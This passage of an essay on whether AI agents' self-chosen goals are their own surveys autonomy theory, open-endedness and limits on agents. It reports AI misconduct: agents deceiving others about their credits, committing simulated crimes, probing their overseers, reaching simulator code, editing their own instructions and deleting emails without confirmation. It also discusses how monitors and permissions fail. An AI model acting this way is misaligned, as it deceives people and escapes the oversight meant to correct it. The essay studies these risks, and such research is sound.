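| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70% | 99% | 53% | 1.51 |
| GPT-5 | 87% | 22% | 93% | 0.12 |
| Qwen3 32B | 68% | 19% | 94% | 0.20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 7% | 16% | 93% | 0.12 |
| Centaur | 26% | 17% | 35% | 1.41 |

On the test, GPT-5 and Qwen3 scored about as well as a player who knows a single recipe would, which is 17% plus a little for lucky guesses. Molinaro and colleagues compare the two models' repetition to reward hacking, in which a system exploits an easy way to get positive feedback. The models may instead have taken filling the flask to be the point of the game, since their prompt explained the rules without asking them to learn anything. But nobody asked the human players to learn all the recipes either,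 and most explored anyway.

Claude Sonnet 4.5's favourite potion was the first on the list in all 50 runs, and it kept choosing that potion even though it rarely found the recipe. Its apparent preference for easy potions may therefore come partly from the list order, which differed between versions of the game. When the researchers replaced potions with acrobatic moves under the same rules, its share of correct attempts rose from 7% to 45%, while the other models' shares changed much less.

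The lack of variety between Gemini 2.5 Pro's runs was clearest on the test, where almost every run got a perfect score while human scores ranged widely. Across all the measures combined, every model's runs were further from the nearest person than people were from one another.

In a second game, players filled fishing nets with one kind of animal at a time and lost their catch if they switched to another. People tend to stick with one kind even when switching would be better. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3 persisted about as much as people, and GPT-5 persisted more. Claude Sonnet 4.5 switched in only 10 of 40 runs, once in each, while Centaur switched too readily. The human data for this game were already public, so Gemini may have behaved like people because it was trained on those data.

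### What steered the choices

The agents' surroundings seem to strongly affect what they do. Claude Opus 4.1 reflected on its own nature in all three of Szeider's runs, where it had only memories and an operator. Claude Opus 4.7, on an island with cubes and hills, mostly built, climbed and drew. The model versions and prompts differed, so the comparison is loose. But the early island agents that found signs of an experiment began to write about their own situation, as Szeider's agents did.

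The objects on the island also suggested particular goals. A ring makes a natural hoop, a rock makes a natural bowling ball, and twelve cubes are exactly enough for a clock face. The menu in the alchemy game allowed only six goals, so an agent could not have expressed an unusual idea.

Training data probably supplied much of the rest, because basketball, Orion and heart-shaped memorials come from human culture and the island's instructions mention none of them. Cloos and colleagues argue that memorized examples can't fully explain Eko's behaviour, since the island was new and the agents learned things there that improved their test scores. That argument is good for techniques such as throwing in mid-jump but weaker for the choice of goals, because an agent can use a newly discovered technique to build something it has read about many times. The agent that kept writing password generators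 also drew on familiar examples, though the island agents combined theirs in more unusual ways.

Model families differed in all three studies, but not consistently. OpenAI's models always made projects in Szeider's study, mostly tended their files on the island, and brewed one potion over and over in the alchemy game. These are three quite different behaviours, and "a narrow focus on completing tasks" describes them only loosely. Claude models are even harder to describe as a group. Opus 4.7 was the most varied agent on the island, while Sonnet 4.5 was among the most repetitive players of the alchemy game. The models, the software and the amount of reasoning all differed between these studies, and no study tested the same model with and without a world to explore.

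The alchemy game's measurements are the firmest, because the researchers could count choices directly and compare them with those of 175 people. Agents had much more freedom in the other two studies, but the findings depend on how their behaviour was labelled. Szeider sorted 18 runs into patterns he defined himself, and a language model did most of the labelling in the island study.

Szeider suggests that these default tendencies could help predict what a deployed agent will do when its task is ambiguous or it has nothing left to do, but none of the three studies tested agents at work. If an agent's surroundings matter as much as the island results suggest, a prediction would have to consider the files, tools and notes it can access as well as the model.

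## Whether the goals are the agent's own

No person asked the agents on the simulated island to build a memorial to a lost ring. But a company had trained the model, a program kept prompting it to continue, and the idea of a heart-shaped memorial comes from human culture. Whether such a goal is the agent's own depends on what "own" means, and researchers in several fields have given different answers.

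The differences are easier to see in a simpler machine, such as a factory robot that attaches tyres to cars. When its battery runs low, it leaves the line and charges itself without waiting for an order.

### Adopted and generated goals

*A Formal Framework for Agency and Autonomy* (Luck and d'Inverno, 1995) defines an agent as any object that serves a goal, even if the goal belongs to someone else. A coffee cup is only an object when nobody is using it, but it becomes an agent when it holds somebody's coffee, because it has then *adopted* the drinker's goal.

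If every agent got its goals from another agent, the chain would never end. Luck and d'Inverno end the chain with *autonomous* agents, which generate goals from their own motivations. A motivation such as greed does not describe a state of the world, but it can produce a goal that does, such as robbing a bank.

Luck and d'Inverno's example of a potentially autonomous machine is a robot much like the one above. Its motivations are achievement (attaching tyres), hunger (keeping its power up) and self-preservation (avoiding breakdowns). It normally sets itself goals to do with tyres, but it may switch to recharging when its power is low or to pausing when it is about to overheat. They call this robot autonomous because it generates these goals in response to its environment.

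Luck, d'Inverno and Munroe, in *Autonomy*, hold that an agent either is autonomous or isn't. They contrast this with a common practical view that equates autonomy with independence and measures it by degrees, so that an agent that shares a decision with three others has less autonomy than one that decides alone. In their account, an agent that needs help keeps its full autonomy, and it can even take on other agents' goals if doing so serves its own ends.

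Castelfranchi (1995), in *Guarantees for Autonomy in Cognitive Agent Architecture*, also requires that an agent adopt goals out of self-interest. He separates *executive* autonomy, over how to reach a goal, from *motivational* autonomy, over which goals to have. A coding agent that works for hours on a user's /goal command has a lot of executive autonomy but little motivational autonomy, because it takes on the objective without considering what it would gain.

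The weak point of Luck and d'Inverno's definition is that it leaves out where the motivations come from. The robot's "achievement" is the factory owner's purpose, which an engineer wrote into the robot. The same machine would count as non-autonomous if a supervisor sent it the instruction "attach tyres" every morning.

The developmental researchers' term "autotelic" works similarly. Colas and colleagues point out that engineers can often turn an externally motivated agent into an autotelic one by moving the goal generator inside the agent. This makes the goals the agent's own only in the sense that the agent selects them internally, regardless of who built the generator.

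### What a living thing has at stake

Supporters of the *enactive* approach, which treats the mind as an extension of the way organisms keep themselves alive, would deny that this robot has its own goals. Froese and Ziemke (2009), in *Enactive artificial intelligence*, call a goal extrinsic if it comes from outside the system and intrinsic if the system generates it. A thermostat keeps a room at 20 degrees, but that goal belongs to the people who designed and set the device.

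Froese and Ziemke argue that extra machinery does not change this. One of their examples is a robot with two additional inputs that stand for hunger and thirst. The inputs affect its behaviour, but in their view "it wants to drink" is at best a metaphor, because only an observer gives the inputs that meaning. Their argument would apply equally to the tyre robot's hunger.

On this view, the robot lacks a reason of its own to keep going. Froese and Ziemke take this idea from the philosopher Hans Jonas, who compared organisms with a target-seeking torpedo. A torpedo exists whether or not its mechanism is running, while an organism exists only as long as it keeps itself going. The factory can switch off its robot for the winter and find it unchanged in spring, but an animal dies soon after its metabolism stops.

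Kiverstein, Kirchhoff and Froese (2022), in *The Problem of Meaning*, set out two conditions for an agent to be the source of its own goals:

- *Autonomy* here means that the system consists of processes that keep one another going and would break down without one another. In a cell, for instance, the membrane holds in the chemistry that rebuilds the membrane.
- *Adaptivity*, a condition that comes from the philosopher Ezequiel Di Paolo, means that the system can detect when it is drifting towards the limits of its survival and change course before it reaches them. A bacterium does this when it swims towards food and away from substances that block its metabolism.

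The tyre robot arguably has a crude form of adaptivity, because it recharges before its battery is empty. But it fails the test of autonomy, because its motors and circuits would still be there if the battery died. Oudeyer and Kaplan also denied that a robot's drive to keep its battery full is intrinsic, but their reason was that charging is only a means to something else. The enactive researchers think that intrinsic goals begin with the need to keep existing, and that the robot doesn't truly have this need.

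Building a robot that continually produces its own body has proved difficult. Di Paolo therefore proposed looking for self-sustaining patterns in behaviour, and Kiverstein and colleagues think that such patterns could ground a robot's values and goals. CURIOUS, the robot arm that practised lifting more when its skill at lifting declined, partly resembles such a pattern. But while its skills depended on the rule that sent it back to practise, the rule would have kept running even if the arm had lost every skill.

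Froese and Ziemke acknowledge that their link between a precarious existence and meaning is not logically necessary, and ask readers to judge it by how coherent a theory it supports. The idea that life devises its own goals is also disputed. Quanta Magazine's *Is Life Just Different?* (2026) discusses whether it serves any scientific purpose, and some biologists think natural selection already explains everything it is meant to explain.

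### Shea's path

The philosopher Nicholas Shea (2026), in *AI systems do not (yet) have purposes of their own*, accepts that AI agents, unlike rocks and glaciers, have purposes. But he argues that these purposes are currently imposed from outside, whereas living things have purposes of their own. In nature, he holds, purposes and goal-directed behaviour arise together in a way that they do not in current AI.

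Shea applies this even to AI systems that pursue goals their makers did not want. OpenAI's o3 spent most of a week looking for a spreadsheet against the organizers' wishes, but on his view the search would still not be o3's own purpose.

Shea doesn't think that only biological material can give rise to such purposes. He describes a path that AI systems could take, and sees "tiny hints" that they have started on it. *Could Machines Develop Autonomous Agency?* ties agency to the precariousness of life, including the need to find food and avoid being eaten, and concludes that machines are unlikely to develop it. Shea thinks developers have a choice, and he would like them to make AI a more powerful tool while leaving living things as the only source of purposes.

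### Goals that grow out of a history

In *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*, van Lier and Muñoz-Gil (2024) want a standard for agency that requires neither life nor consciousness. They define an agent as a system that things can be "up to". For example, it is up to a cat whether it pushes a glass off the table, but not whether it sheds hair, and it is not up to a Mars rover whether it explores.

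Their standard allows the starting goals to come from outside the agent. They say every autonomous system begins with goals from a designer, who may be a programmer or, metaphorically, mother nature. An agent then develops new goals while pursuing the old ones. For example, a capuchin monkey that wants food learns from other monkeys to crack things open with a stone, and may then start trying to crack open any object it finds.

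Three factors shape the new goals: what the agent has learned and done so far, the ways it can act, and its surroundings. The agent's actions change all three. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil found each factor in some language-model system but judged that no system yet combined them all. In Smallville, characters run by ChatGPT remembered their days and changed their plans, for instance when one character invited others to a Valentine's party, but the town was a simulation. Coscientist, a GPT-4 system, ran real chemistry experiments but started afresh after each one, so it had no history of its own.

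The island agents seem to come close to this standard. Their notes carried over from hour to hour, they added techniques to their repertoire, and some of their later goals grew out of earlier ones. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil might object that a simulation is too limited because its code fixes the effects of every action beforehand, but effects fixed in advance can still be unforeseen. Six of the agents discovered a rule about throwing that the island's designers didn't know was there.

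### Evolution chose human drives too

The most common argument against all such claims is that the designer chose the drive, the drive produces the goals, and the goals are therefore the designer's. *Machine Intentions* presents the general form of this argument as a sceptic's question about how an artifact could ever act of its own accord if its design specification completely determines its purpose.

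The usual reply to the argument that an agent's goals belong to the designer who supplied its drives is that evolution supplied human drives. People don't choose to feel hunger, fear or curiosity, yet these drives lie behind much of what they want. By the same argument, a person's plan to cook dinner would belong to natural selection. Few people accept that, so the fact that something else supplied a drive isn't enough to show that the resulting goal isn't the agent's own.

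How well the parallel holds depends on the kind of machine:

| | A person's hunger | A battery drive that an engineer wrote | Habits a language model got from training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the agent choose it? | No | No | No |
| Did its source want something from it? | No | Yes | Partly |
| Can others rewrite it? | Hardly | Yes, by editing the code | Yes, by retraining the model |
| What happens if the agent ignores it? | It starves | It stops until someone charges it | Usually nothing |

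The parallel holds in the first row, and that is enough to defeat the argument as stated. It fails in the second because evolution is not another possible owner of the goals. Castelfranchi's *Purposiveness of Human Behavior* describes the function of an evolved behaviour as an effect that helps to reproduce the behaviour. A tool's function is what people made it for and use it for. Hunger spread because hungry animals ate, and no one had a purpose for it, whereas the engineer wanted tyres on cars.

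Whether anyone intended a drive doesn't settle whether the drive is the agent's own. A sceptic who says that a drive belongs to whoever intended it has to accept strange results. Suppose parents chose genes that gave their daughter a love of music because they wanted a musician in the family. If she took up the cello at thirty, the decision would still seem to be hers. And if a manufacturing fault made a vacuum cleaner circle table legs, it would be odd to call this habit the vacuum cleaner's own goal, even though nobody intended it.

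Nachkov and colleagues built a language-model agent that chose to write password generators. Nobody had told it to, and the choice apparently came from its training data. A design specification does not fully determine goals like these, so the sceptic's premise is false for such systems. But the agent is still more like the vacuum cleaner than the cellist. The cellist will spend years of her life on the cello, she may come to resent her love of music and stop, and her parents cannot directly change that love. These differences do more to make the goal hers than its origin does.

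### What each side would need to observe

The disagreement is about how much weight to give to where the drive came from, whether the agent has something at stake, and whether it can revise the drive.

Experiments can reveal a lot about where an agent's goals come from. The island agents stayed about as varied without the file that described them as curious, so the file was probably not the main source of the variety. Researchers could test o3 in the same way by deleting its notes about the spreadsheet and seeing whether the search resumes.

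Before researchers can trace where an agent's goal came from, they have to show that the agent has one. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* finds no established method for this. It tests a language-model agent on a grid, combining the agent's behaviour with evidence from its internal representations. *Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence* proposes interventions to distinguish systems that really store a goal from those that only appear to have one. Either method could help to locate a goal, but neither could show that the goal is the agent's own. Tracing its source would not settle that question, since a person's love of football also has a traceable source and is still their own.

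A system would show evidence of a stake if its continued existence depended on what it did and it responded to threats its designers never listed. Some island agents rested by answering every automatic message with a full stop, and this did them no harm. An engineer could make an agent's survival depend on its actions by requiring it to earn the computing time it runs on. The enactive researchers would probably object that the engineer could lift this rule at any moment, while an organism's need for food follows from how its body works.

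To show that an agent can revise its drives, researchers would have to see its own experience cause a lasting change in what it cares about. The island agent that cancelled its false juggling record doesn't meet this standard, because it corrected a belief but kept its aim of setting records. It would have come closer if it had given up on records altogether.

People have only a limited ability to change their own motivations. They can fast, but they can't decide to stop being hungry. A program allowed to rewrite its standing instruction could replace it entirely, so on this measure a machine might one day own its goals more fully than a person does. But the program would need a motive for the change, and that motive would also have come from somewhere, which would restart the regress that Luck and d'Inverno ended with motivations.

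Freedom to revise goals also has a drawback. Shea argues in *Representation and Agency* that agents need stable ways of weighing their goals against one another. His example is a guest who wants both food and his friends' respect, and who would undermine himself if he kept switching which one he favoured. An agent that rewrote its standing instruction every hour would have the same problem, because it would abandon each purpose before achieving much.

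## Keeping self-chosen goals within limits

An agent's actions affect other people whether it chose its goals or was given them. People can examine a fixed task before they let a program start on it, but not a goal that the agent hasn't generated yet.

Suppose an agent works on an office computer under a standing instruction to discover as many diverse things as possible. It sorts a folder of old photographs by location. Then it tries to open the payroll file with passwords from somebody's notes, and one of them works. Both goals are new, and the agent achieves both. A reward for novelty or learning progress does not distinguish between them, because it does not measure whether anyone objects. The same procedure generated both goals, so making it less inventive might also stop the agent from sorting the photographs. In August 2026 METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, reported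 that agents in an evaluation had pursued a goal nobody had assigned.

### Creativity against control

Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman gave an early account of the problem in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (2020). They distinguished between what a designer wants, what the algorithm rewards and what the resulting agents pursue. In ordinary machine learning, the designer rewards something close to what she wants, but in an open-ended system she can only reward conditions that she hopes will produce something good, much like someone regulating an economy.

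Ecoffet and colleagues' main example is evolution, which they analyse as if its purpose had been to produce beneficial intelligence. Evolution rewarded only survival and reproduction. People came to want food and sex, which served those ends, but now they overeat and use birth control. Safety researchers usually try to prevent this kind of divergence. Ecoffet and colleagues point out that it also made room for much of what people value, such as love and justice, which a society focused only on reproduction would discard as inefficient.

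The example is less reassuring than it sounds, because the people who approve of the divergence are the ones who diverged. An agent's designer is in evolution's position, and she may not like the goals her agents develop.

Ecoffet and colleagues also asked whether a search can find good results without ever trying catastrophic ones. They proposed a simple test in which the goal is to discover as many new behaviours as possible without crashing into a wall even once. This is hard because a search normally identifies the behaviours that cause crashes by trying them. They offered few confident recommendations, and their examples of human intervention in nature had mixed results. Breeders made foxes tame in 30 generations, but the release of cane toads in Australia did great ecological damage without solving the problem that prompted it.

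### The argument that superhuman AI needs open-endedness

If open-ended systems are so hard to control, one option is not to build them. Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, argue that anyone who wants superhuman AI can't avoid it. Their definition involves an observer who watches a system's outputs and learns to predict them. Let $\ell(t,T)$ be the observer's error on output $T$ after seeing the first $t$ outputs. The system is novel if

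$$\forall t,\ \forall T>t,\ \exists T'>T:\quad \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T')] > \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)]$$

and learnable if $\mathbb{E}[\ell(t',T)] < \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)]$ whenever $t<t'<T$. An observer who stops learning will always meet something harder to predict later, while one who keeps watching predicts better. Television static eventually fails the novelty condition, and a television that jumps between unrelated channels fails the learnability condition. An open-ended system meets both.

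One argument holds that a superhuman AI must keep finding solutions that are new to people, because by definition it can do a wide range of tasks better than any person. A model trained on a fixed dataset can't do this forever, because an observer who had learned the same data would eventually stop being surprised by the model. The AI must therefore keep generating its own experience, and setting its own goals is one way to do that.

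Even if this is right, it doesn't show that the AI must choose its own goals. Hughes and colleagues count AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, as open-ended because it kept finding strategies that surprised experts and that experts could learn from. It found these new strategies while its goal of winning at Go stayed the same. AlphaGo is a narrow system, though, and a general one might need more freedom.

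Hughes and colleagues treat safety as a minimum requirement. By their definition, a system stops being open-ended for people once they can no longer understand its outputs, so they consider understanding necessary for usefulness as well as safety. They also say nobody yet knows how to direct a system towards an objective while keeping it open-ended.

### Why approval expires

Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents*, reply that nobody can certify such a system once and for all. They define the estimated risk of an output $A$ at time $t$ as

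$$R_t(A) = \mathbb{E}[\,h(A) \mid M_t\,]$$

where $h(A)$ is the harm it does and $M_t$ is what the observer has learned so far. An output is acceptable if its risk is below a threshold. Certification fails when an early output passes and a later one doesn't. With a threshold of 0.05, the office agent's photographs might score 0.001 and its payroll experiment 0.4. An inspector who approved the agent on Monday's record would have approved it for Tuesday as well.

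The formula describes this failure but doesn't show how often it happens. Open-endedness guarantees that later outputs will be harder to predict, but they can still be harmless.

Sheth and colleagues also claim that safety, speed and novelty form an "impossible triangle", in which improving any two must worsen the third. Their example is OpenClaw, the agent program described earlier. Within 60 days of its launch, it reportedly had more than 300,000 users and a public registry of over 5,400 skills, in which a security audit found 512 vulnerabilities. This shows that safety work lagged behind growth in one project, but not that it had to. A better simulator, for instance, could make exploration safer without slowing it down. Sheth and colleagues don't call for a general halt, and would allow freer exploration in art and games than in robotics or medicine.

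### Six places for a limit

Designers can limit an agent at several points between the choice of a goal and its effects:

| Where the limit sits | What it stops | What it misses | What it costs in discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal space | Goals that the agent can't express | Side effects, and harmful combinations of harmless parts | Every useful goal that needs the missing parts |
| Filter on proposed goals | Goals that the checker recognises as harmful | Harmless goals pursued by harmful means | Unusual goals that the checker wrongly rejects |
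| Standing instruction | Whatever the model understands and obeys | Forbidden acts when the model ignores, misreads or loses the rule | Little for a narrow ban, whole fields for a broad one |
| Permissions | Certain actions, whatever the goal | Harm done with permitted tools | Goals that need the missing tool |
| Human review | What a person notices and understands in time | Harm hidden by volume or complexity | Speed |
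| The world the agent acts in | Harm outside the walls | Escape, and harm after the agent leaves | Whatever only the real world can teach |

A narrow goal space firmly limits what an agent can aim at, but not what it causes by accident. This limit nearly disappears when goals are sentences. An agent without the word "fire" in its vocabulary could still aim to "make the shed as hot as possible", but it could not learn to light a stove.

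A filter checks each goal the agent proposes without shrinking the range of goals it can choose from. Suppose an agent proposes 10,000 goals, 50 of them harmful. A filter that catches 95% of the harmful goals and wrongly rejects 5% of the others will let through two or three harmful goals and reject about 500 harmless ones, so roughly nine in ten of its rejections will be mistakes. These mistakes probably fall mostly on unusual goals, which the designers built the agent to find. Sheth and colleagues suggest confining exploration to a set distance from behaviour known to be safe, but that limit would also exclude the most novel goals. The data gate in self-play worked well because Python could test whether a program ran, but no such test exists for harm.

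### Written rules in a virtual town

The standing instruction is the easiest place to put a limit, since a designer only has to write a sentence. In *Emergence World* (2026), Akkil, Kokku and colleagues at the company Emergence AI tested written rules on agents that ran for 15 days. They built five copies of a simulated town, each with ten agents. Four towns each ran on a different model, and the fifth ran on a mixture of all four.

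The agents had roles, such as explorer or conflict mediator, and a broad instruction to "live, explore, thrive, excel, evolve and find fulfillment". Their energy ran down constantly, and an agent died when its energy reached zero. Recharging cost credits, which agents earned by convincing the others that their work deserved a grant. They could also punch one another, steal credits and burn buildings, and the prompts and tool descriptions identified these acts as criminal.

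The crime counts below come from *Emergence World*, a shorter report on Emergence AI's website. The last column gives the number of lies that Akkil and colleagues confirmed against the town's records.

| Model | Agents alive at the end | Crimes | Confirmed lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 0 | 18 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 683 | 5 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 | 183 | 4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | 2 | 0 |
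| Mixture | 3 | 352 | 12 |

The Grok agents were all dead after about four days. The GPT-5-mini agents broke few rules but did too little to stay alive, and all died within a week. For the mixed town, the paper breaks down only 237 crimes by agent, and neither document explains why this differs from 352.

The written rules therefore held in one town, nearly held in another and failed badly in the other three. But the experiment tested whether a model obeys a ban when other text conflicts with it. The prompt listed punching among the ways to gain influence, which every agent needed, and then added that violence was criminal. The arson tool's description told agents to use it only if "driven to destruction, revenge, or chaos". The conflict mediator's role called for "physical confrontations".

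The Claude agents committed no crimes, but they told the most confirmed lies. Typically, an agent with unspent credits told several others that it had none and was about to shut down. Their 18 confirmed lies come from only a few episodes, because the count includes each message separately. The prompts that Akkil and colleagues print forbid violence, theft and arson but don't mention lying. A model that follows the listed rules may still do harm that the rules don't mention.

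Akkil and colleagues also argue that an agent's safety depends on its neighbours. Grok agents committed violations in 4.6% of their actions among themselves and 0.4% in the mixed town. But the three Grok agents in the mixed town held only three of its ten roles, so the two rates aren't directly comparable. Claude agents committed no violations among themselves and three in 8,168 actions in the mixed town. One agent committed all three, against a neighbour who had twice burned down its home, so they are weak evidence of a change in norms. Akkil and colleagues report one run per town, though they say repeated runs looked similar overall, and they used cheaper models rather than each company's best.

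### Harmful choices without harmful instructions

The town put its agents under pressure to survive. In *The Shadow Self*, Chen and colleagues left threats, malicious requests and faulty tools out of their scenarios. They had a language model expand lists of motives and risky actions into detailed workplace scenarios, then filtered out the poor ones. Each scenario gave the agent a background, memories, tools and an instruction to act on its own.

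In one example, an AI system summarises patient records for a crowded hospital while a nurse waits for the next summary and another ambulance is on its way. The system has a tool for summarising and one for uploading files to an outside service. It would cause harm if it sent the records to the outside service to save time, which nobody asked it to do. A filter that examined only the goal of working quickly would approve it, because that goal is reasonable.

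Chen and colleagues tested 21 agents and found that unprompted harmful choices were common. A second model judged the agents' behavior, and people checked its verdicts. Detailed scenarios led to more harmful choices than brief ones, and the character given to the agent had a strong effect. Safety instructions in the prompt and separate guardrail software were unstable or helped little. Because the researchers wrote a temptation into each scenario, the results show that agents can choose harm unprompted, but not how often they would do so in ordinary work.

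### Agents that change their own rules

A written limit can also disappear while the agent is running. Sheth and colleagues describe two reported incidents with OpenClaw. In one, a user had told the agent to ask for confirmation before acting on an email inbox, but the software dropped that instruction when it shortened the long conversation to save space. The agent began deleting emails, and the user could not stop it remotely. In the other, an agent scheduled a nightly job that added new instructions to the file describing its own character. Nobody noticed the change in its behaviour for two weeks.

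Two incidents can't show how often agents drift, and measurements are scarce. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, surveyed 1,250 papers on systems that improve themselves. They note that an improved answer lasts only until the task ends, while changes to an agent's instructions, skills and memory accumulate indefinitely. Self-improvement loops with a weak test of what counts as better tend to confirm their own mistakes or lose variety. In nearly all the papers, people still audit the results, and few systems rewrite their own standard of success without human review. The three researchers consider measuring self-improvement well enough for governance the field's most neglected area.

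### Permissions and review

Both OpenClaw failures would have been harder if the software had enforced the limit. A mail program can refuse to delete anything until the user presses a button, and that requirement remains when the conversation is shortened. A read-only file stops an agent from editing its own character, though it also stops the agent from recording its user's preferences there.

Emergence AI's town already worked this way for some actions. Agents could vote only at the town hall, and the software rejected votes cast anywhere else, whatever the agent argued. Akkil and colleagues recommend similar checks for dangerous actions. They argue that training alone can't guarantee safety, citing a 2024 proof by Wolf and colleagues that some prompt can bring out any behaviour to which a model gives even a small probability. Emergence AI concludes that such agents need formally verified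 limits. The argument is reasonable, but the town did not test it, because the software did not block theft or arson in any of the five versions. Blocking crimes also wouldn't have stopped the Claude agents from lying, because they lied through the ordinary messaging tools they needed to cooperate.

People therefore have to watch for violations that the permissions allow. The agents in the five towns took 70,489 actions, which one person would need about 196 hours to read at ten seconds each. Akkil and colleagues had a language model look for violations instead, then checked its accusations of lying against the records. Of the 28 accusations in the mixed town, 12 were true, 7 were false, and 9 could not be settled. Some of the false accusations were against agents that had truthfully reported a theft. When a request to the checking model failed, the software recorded all 50 actions in the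 batch as free of violations.

An agent's plans can also include its reviewers. According to Emergence AI, an agent named Mira, whose role in the towns was to run social experiments on other agents, also began testing whether its public posts could influence the people running the experiment.

### Play in a contained world

The best argument for letting agents choose their goals freely in a simulation is that their mistakes there do no real damage, as with the 683 crimes in the Gemini town. Cloos and colleagues kept the agents on their island off the internet and recorded everything, so that they could replay a whole run. The agents still gained skills, which were stored in text files, so a person could read what an agent had learned and delete parts of it before letting it act anywhere else. People can therefore inspect skills afterwards instead of trying to approve goals in advance, which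 is impossible.

This arrangement is safe only if the agents stay isolated, and some of the island's early agents found the simulator's code before the researchers isolated them. The island was also safe because it contained little that an agent could harm. Watching an agent throw a rock at cubes for 30 hours gives no evidence of how it would behave near a window. Adding windows, neighbours and money to the simulation would make the test more informative, but the agent could also learn to cheat its neighbours.

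Ecoffet and colleagues suggested a way to test whether agents stay safe when they leave a simulated world. Researchers would train agents in a crude simulator, then observe them in a more accurate one that stands in for reality. If an agent starts behaving dangerously in the second simulator, nobody gets hurt. Ecoffet and colleagues acknowledged that even the better simulator would not fully represent the real world.
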